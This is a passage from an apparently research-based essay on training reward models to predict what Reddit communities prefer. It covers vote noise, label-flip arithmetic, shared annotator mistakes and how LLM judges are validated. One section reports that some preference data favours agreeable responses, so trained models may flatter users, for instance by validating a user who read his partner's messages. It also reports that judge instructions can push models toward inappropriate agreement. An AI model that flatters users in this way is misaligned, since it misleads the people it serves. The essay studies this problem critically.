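|---|---|---|
| One upvote | Up 11% | No clear effect |
| One downvote | Down 5% | Down 37% |

Vote-derived pairs consist of comments, so the last figure is the worrying one. If two comments are equally good and a stranger downvotes one of them early, the other should end up with a score about 1.6 times as high on average. That is less than the factor of two that SHP and ComPRed require, so the threshold gives some protection. But scores vary enormously, since a few comments get thousands of votes and most get hardly any, so some pairs will cross the threshold because of one early vote.

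Timing leaves an even clearer trace. Park and colleagues trained a separate model for each of their subreddits to predict which of two comments had the higher score, and gave it more information in steps:

| What the model saw | Average accuracy, 13 subreddits | r/AskWomen |
|---|---|---|
| The comment | 61.7% | 60.2% |
| The comment and the post | 66.1% | 66.3% |
| The comment, the post and the posting time | 73.9% | 80.8% |

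Knowing when someone posted a comment helped predict votes more than knowing what the comment was replying to, adding 14.5 points on r/AskWomen. The later comment didn't have to be the winner in these pairs, so they show how much raw votes depend on timing. If a researcher trains a reward model on raw votes without recording the time, the model can only fit the effect of timing using the text.

An article's position on the page also affects how many upvotes it gets. In *Popularity and Quality in Social News Aggregators*, Stoddard (2015) studied Hacker News, a technology site that works much like Reddit. He compared articles that had entered the main ranking with exactly three upvotes, within half an hour of submission. Some started on the first page and others on the second, depending on what else was in the ranking. Those that started on the first page finished with a median of 35 upvotes,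 compared with 5 for those that started on the second.

Even so, Stoddard concludes that votes are a better guide than these effects suggest. He tracked votes on Reddit and Hacker News every ten minutes and estimated how many each article would have received if all articles had been shown equally often and without visible scores. The most popular articles were mostly the best by this measure too. He studied submitted articles, though, and too few voters may see a comment at the bottom of a long thread to judge it fairly. He also defines quality as whatever voters like when position doesn't influence them, so the r/AskHistorians moderators' complaint about voters who lack expertise would still apply.

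Vote-derived pairs therefore contain a real signal and a lot of noise, which fits the GuessTheKarma finding that most players preferred the higher-scoring image in 68% of pairs. Some of the noise, such as a stranger's early downvote, is close to random, but posting early gives a systematic advantage that more data doesn't remove.

### What does the community's name add?

Kumar and colleagues trained two reward models for each topic. One saw the subreddit's name and the other didn't.

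| Topic | Without the name | With the name |
|---|---|---|
| Gender | 63.3% | 64.5% |
| History | 64.1% | 65.2% |
| Politics | 63.4% | 64.2% |
| Finance | 65.7% | 66.0% |
| Science | 66.1% | 66.2% |

The gain for history is less certain than the gain for gender because the history forums had only 591 test questions, while the gender forums had 9,158.

Kumar and colleagues suggest that the subreddit's name is redundant when the question already reveals the subreddit, as a question about string theory probably would. They tested this on ComPO's responses by training a classifier to guess the subreddit from the question. ComPO beat the baseline more often when the classifier was less confident. The effect was statistically significant but tiny. They estimate that if the classifier's probability for the correct subreddit falls from 90% to 10%, a ComPO win rate of 57% rises to just over 58%.

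The way the pairs are made may be a better explanation. Both comments in a pair come from the same thread, so people who chose to post in that forum wrote both of them. On r/Conservative, most pairs will contrast one conservative's comment with another's. r/Conservative and r/AskALiberal differ greatly in what people post, but comparing comments within one thread mostly removes that difference. The comments in a pair then differ mainly in how funny, clear or well informed they are, and forums disagree less about those qualities.

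The subreddit's name does help somewhat, however. Kumar and colleagues also gave ComPO the name of a random subreddit on the same topic. GPT-4 chose the resulting response over the one written for the right subreddit only 41% of the time in politics and 44% in history. In finance the figure was 48%, so the wrong name made little difference there.

Li, Sclar and colleagues (2025), in *PrefPalette*, tried to give the preference model more information than a community's name. They chose 19 attributes of a comment, nine of style (such as humour and verbosity) and ten of values (such as tradition and security). A large language model rewrote real comments at five levels of each attribute, for instance from very unsupportive to very supportive, while keeping the content the same. Small models learned to recognise each attribute from these rewrites. The preference model then learned from votes how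 much weight to give each attribute in each context.

| Model | Average, 45 subreddits | r/AskHistorians | Average on data from January 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, without training on the votes | 57.9% | 66.8% | Not reported |
| Trained on the text | 80.9% | 89.0% | 56.2% |
| Trained on the text and posting time | 83.7% | 90.5% | 68.0% |
| PrefPalette | 84.9% | 91.6% | 69.3% |

PrefPalette beats GPT-4o by 27 percentage points. The paper's headline figure of 46.6% is the relative improvement. Most of the gain comes from training on votes, and the attributes add 1.2 points over the best model without them.

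The drop in the last column is harder to explain. Li and colleagues trained the models on votes from 2022 and tested them on comments from January 2023. PrefPalette lost more than 15 points, and the model that had seen only text fell nearly to chance. A forum's taste can't change that fast. The models may have learned which topics and jokes were popular in 2022. The test votes may also have been incomplete, because the researchers collected their data that same January, when some of the comments were probably still gathering votes. In either case, 69% seems a safer estimate than 85% of such a model's accuracy on new threads.

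The attributes offer a way to see what the model learned, and some of it looks right. Verbosity had the most influence on r/AskHistorians and sarcasm on r/MaliciousCompliance, a forum for stories about following orders to the letter. But the researchers found a correlation of only 0.12 between comments' length and their votes on r/AskHistorians. Longer answers do better there, but length alone is a very weak predictor of which of two answers will win.

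### Learning from what a community posts

Gerard and Volkova don't use preference labels. Their method converts every post and reply into a point in a space where similar texts lie close together. To score a new response, it finds the 150 past contexts most similar to the current one and compares the response with the replies they received. The score, which Gerard and Volkova call acceptance density, is high if the response lies where those replies cluster and low if it lies far from them.

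They tested it on vote-derived pairs from SHP, which the method had never seen labelled. For comparison, they used a public reward model trained on SHP's labels:

| Subreddit | Density, no labels | Reward model trained on labels |
|---|---|---|
| r/AskHistorians | 0.72 | 0.74 |
| r/AskHR | 0.71 | 0.75 |
| r/AskScienceFiction | 0.65 | 0.72 |
| r/AskSocialScience | 0.64 | 0.80 |
| r/changemyview | 0.61 | 0.68 |
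| r/AskBaking | 0.60 | 0.65 |
| r/AskCulinary | 0.57 | 0.72 |

Density comes close to the trained model on some forums and falls far short on others. The r/AskHistorians test had only 164 pairs, so a two-point difference there is too small to distinguish from chance.

The method learned from an unlabeled pool of winning and losing comments, so it can only measure how typical a response is. This measure still predicts votes to some extent, which suggests that a fair part of what a reward model learns from votes is what a normal reply on the forum looks like. That is useful for a model that sounds nothing like the community, but less so for choosing between two replies that both sound right, which annotators also find hard.

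The method can also produce meaningless labels. Gerard and Volkova describe a thread about whether pharmacies' own versions of the weight-loss drug semaglutide are safe. Neither generated response fit the discussion, but the method still ranked one, a definition of the keto diet, above the other. A human annotator could have marked both as bad, but this method adds the pair to the training data with one response labelled as better.

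Gerard and Volkova used pairs like these to train models with DPO for the eating-disorder and conflict-documentation communities they studied. In 54% to 58% of comparisons, LLM judges preferred these models' responses to those of a model trained only to imitate the community's posts. For the eating-disorder community on Reddit, the paper's table gives 53.8% but its text gives 58.8%. No member of these communities judged any of the responses.

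### What wrong labels do to a reward model

Suppose a researcher trains on human community judgements after all, and annotators sometimes pick the wrong response. The simplest assumption is that each label has the same chance ε of being flipped, whichever response is better. If the community prefers A with probability p, the share of labels for A will be:

p′ = p(1 − ε) + (1 − p)ε

If 80% of members prefer response A and one label in five is flipped, the share of labels favoring A is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2, or 68%. A reward model trained on enough of these labels will learn the 68%. By the Bradley-Terry formula, the gap between the two responses' scores is ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is the share preferring A. The flipped labels therefore shrink the gap by 46%, from ln(0.80 / 0.20), or 1.39, to ln(0.68 / 0.32), or 0.75.

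The researcher also needs more labels to find out which response is ahead. For a pair that members prefer 80 to 20, the lead over 50% shrinks from 30 points to 18 and the random variation in the labels grows slightly, so she needs about 3.8 times as many labels for the same certainty. For a nearly even pair, the factor is 1 / (1 − 2ε)², or about 2.8.

| Labels flipped | An 80% preference appears as | Shrinkage of the score gap | Labels needed, nearly even pair | Labels needed, 80% pair |
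|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 77% | 13% | 1.2 times | 1.4 times |
| 10% | 74% | 25% | 1.6 times | 1.9 times |
| 20% | 68% | 46% | 2.8 times | 3.8 times |
| 30% | 62% | 65% | 6 times | 9 times |
| 40% | 56% | 83% | 25 times | 38 times |

The bottom of the table shows the realistic case for asking outsiders to predict votes. People guessed the more popular image or tweet about 61% of the time, which is equivalent to flipping 39% of the labels. At that rate, it takes about 21 human predictions to match the information in one vote-derived pair. At 25 cents per prediction, that comes to about $5, while Reddit supplies the votes for free. Votes are the obvious training data for a model that should predict votes, but they contain errors as a measure of what regular members want. If that is what the model should predict, a careful panel of members may be worth the price.

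Random flips are a fairly benign kind of error, because they leave the order of the responses alone. However many labels are flipped, as long as it is fewer than half, the better response still gets more than 50%. If the researcher knows the flip rate, she can even undo the damage by solving the equation for p:

p = (p′ − ε) / (1 − 2ε)

With p′ at 68% and ε at 20%, this gives back the original 80%. To estimate ε, she needs to mix in some pairs with known answers. The correction goes wrong if the flip rate varies. If annotators make more mistakes about r/povertyfinance than about r/personalfinance, and she uses one rate for both, the model's predicted preferences will be too weak for the first forum and too strong for the second.

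#### When everyone makes the same mistake

Errors that annotators share behave quite differently from independent ones. For example, two groups might both be right on 70% of questions, but in the first each person makes her own mistakes, while in the second everyone believes the same stereotype of the forum, which is wrong on the other 30%.

| Labels on each question | Majority right, separate mistakes | Majority right, shared stereotype |
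|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 70% |
| 3 | 78% | 70% |
| 11 | 92% | 70% |
| 39 | Over 99% | 70% |

Tan and colleagues' study of tweets looks much more like the right-hand column, since the majority vote of 39 people was right only 73% of the time.

The second group's kappa would be 1, but a reward model trained on its labels would learn to give the wrong response a much higher score on nearly a third of the questions.

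The reward model may then apply the annotators' mistake more widely. If three outsiders wrongly think that r/povertyfinance likes to hear about coupons, the reward model can learn to score any response that mentions coupons higher, even on questions the outsiders never saw. A language model trained against that reward model will then mention coupons often. More labels from the same kind of annotator would only reinforce the mistake.

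### Does it matter who answers, and in what role?

Evidence from general preference data suggests that the collection protocol affects the data. Community Alignment, Meta's dataset of people's own opinions, isn't about online forums, but it is useful here because Meta collected it so differently from older datasets. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), also at Meta, compared it with two of those older datasets.

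Bhattacharjee and colleagues examined whether people prefer responses that agree with the user, using two preference datasets. In HH-RLHF, which Anthropic released, crowd workers chose the more helpful response as if they had written the request themselves. In Chatbot Arena, users vote on answers to their own questions. A language model, Gemini 3 Flash Preview, rated each response on a seven-step scale from strong challenge to explicit validation. The researchers then counted how often the preferred response was the more agreeable one.

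| Dataset | Preferred response more agreeable | Equally agreeable | Less agreeable | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6 points |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6 points |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 points |

Some of the difference arises because responses in Community Alignment were often equally agreeable. When responses differed in agreeableness, the more agreeable one won 59% of the time in both older datasets, HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena, and 52% of the time in Community Alignment, so a difference remains.

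The two datasets differ most when the user is wrong. For invalid claims about morals or relationships, the gap was +23.4 points in Chatbot Arena and −2.3 in Community Alignment. A reward model trained on Chatbot Arena would therefore tend to give a higher score to a response telling a user that he was right to read his girlfriend's messages, while one trained on Community Alignment would tend to score that response slightly lower.

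Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that the protocols put people in different roles. Someone voting in Chatbot Arena asked the question and may enjoy being agreed with, while an annotator for Community Alignment may think more about values. This is plausible, but the datasets also differ in their questions and in the models that wrote the responses, and the comparison can't separate these causes. The researchers also measured the labels but didn't train a reward model on each dataset.

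The finding suggests that asking annotators to predict other people's preferences may have an advantage for community judgements, because an annotator who predicts what r/AskMen would prefer didn't write the question and isn't the person being flattered. She may still assume that the forum's members like to flatter, and on a support forum she would often be right. An experiment could test this by showing two groups the same responses, then asking one group to judge them as the person who posted and the other to predict the forum's preference.

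Instructions to an LLM judge can shape a model as well. Bhattacharjee and colleagues picked 20 values, such as empathy and social harmony, that seemed likely to make a judge favour agreement. They trained one small model against scoring guides that emphasised these values and another against guides that played them down. After 1,000 training steps, the first model agreed inappropriately about 3 percentage points more often. The effect was modest, and emphasising randomly chosen values sometimes increased inappropriate agreement and sometimes reduced it. A judge for r/AskHR whose instructions describe the forum as "supportive" could also push a model towards agreement, even though nobody on the forum had asked for it.

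### How far do a few human labels certify an LLM judge?

After people check an LLM judge on a small sample, researchers use it on the rest. Kumar and colleagues' annotators judged 239 questions, while GPT-4 judged whole topics' test sets of up to 9,158 questions each. Gerard and Volkova's experts judged 200 examples. Bhattacharjee and colleagues checked their grader on 398 examples, where it matched people about 92% of the time, then applied it to more than 41,000 conversations.

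The match rates are somewhat uncertain because the samples are small. ComPO reports 69.8%, but the true rate could easily be anywhere from 64% to 76%. Gerard and Volkova's 78.4% has a margin of about six points either way. They collected nine verdicts per comparison by asking each of three model judges three times. But a model asked again mostly gives the same verdict, and three models trained on much the same text may make the same mistake, just as three outsiders might.

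A more serious problem is that the match rate doesn't reveal which way the judge errs. Imagine 100 comparisons between ComPO and the baseline, with the judge and the annotators agreeing on 70:

| | Annotators choose ComPO | Annotators choose the baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Judge chooses ComPO | 35 | 20 |
| Judge chooses the baseline | 10 | 35 |

ComPO wins by 55 to 45 according to the judge but loses by 45 to 55 according to the annotators. A judge can therefore match annotators 70% of the time and still pick the wrong model. If the 30 disagreements had split evenly, both would have given the same overall result.

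Something like this may have happened on the history forums, where GPT-4 strongly favoured ComPO and people didn't. It would be easy to check, because ComPO's 239 comparisons are just about enough. With disagreements on 30% of comparisons, it takes about 230 to detect a two-to-one lean. Researchers who validate a judge should publish all four cells of this table, for each forum if they have enough data.

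They should also test the judge against votes. In PrefPalette's comparison, GPT-4o picked the higher-scoring comment only 57.9% of the time, and 53.4% on r/AskOuija, where people answer questions one letter at a time. Asking it to reason first didn't help. The 57.9% figure is slightly lower than people's accuracy with images and tweets, and much lower than GPT-4's 69.8% agreement with ComPO's annotators.

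The two percentages aren't strictly comparable because one is for GPT-4o and real comments, while the other is for an earlier GPT-4 and generated responses, some of which were gibberish and easy to reject. Newer models may also do better at both tasks. But the gap is consistent with judges and annotators having similar ideas about what Reddit users like, when those users often preferred something else. If that is so, a reward model that does well with both judges and annotators could still disappoint the forum's members.
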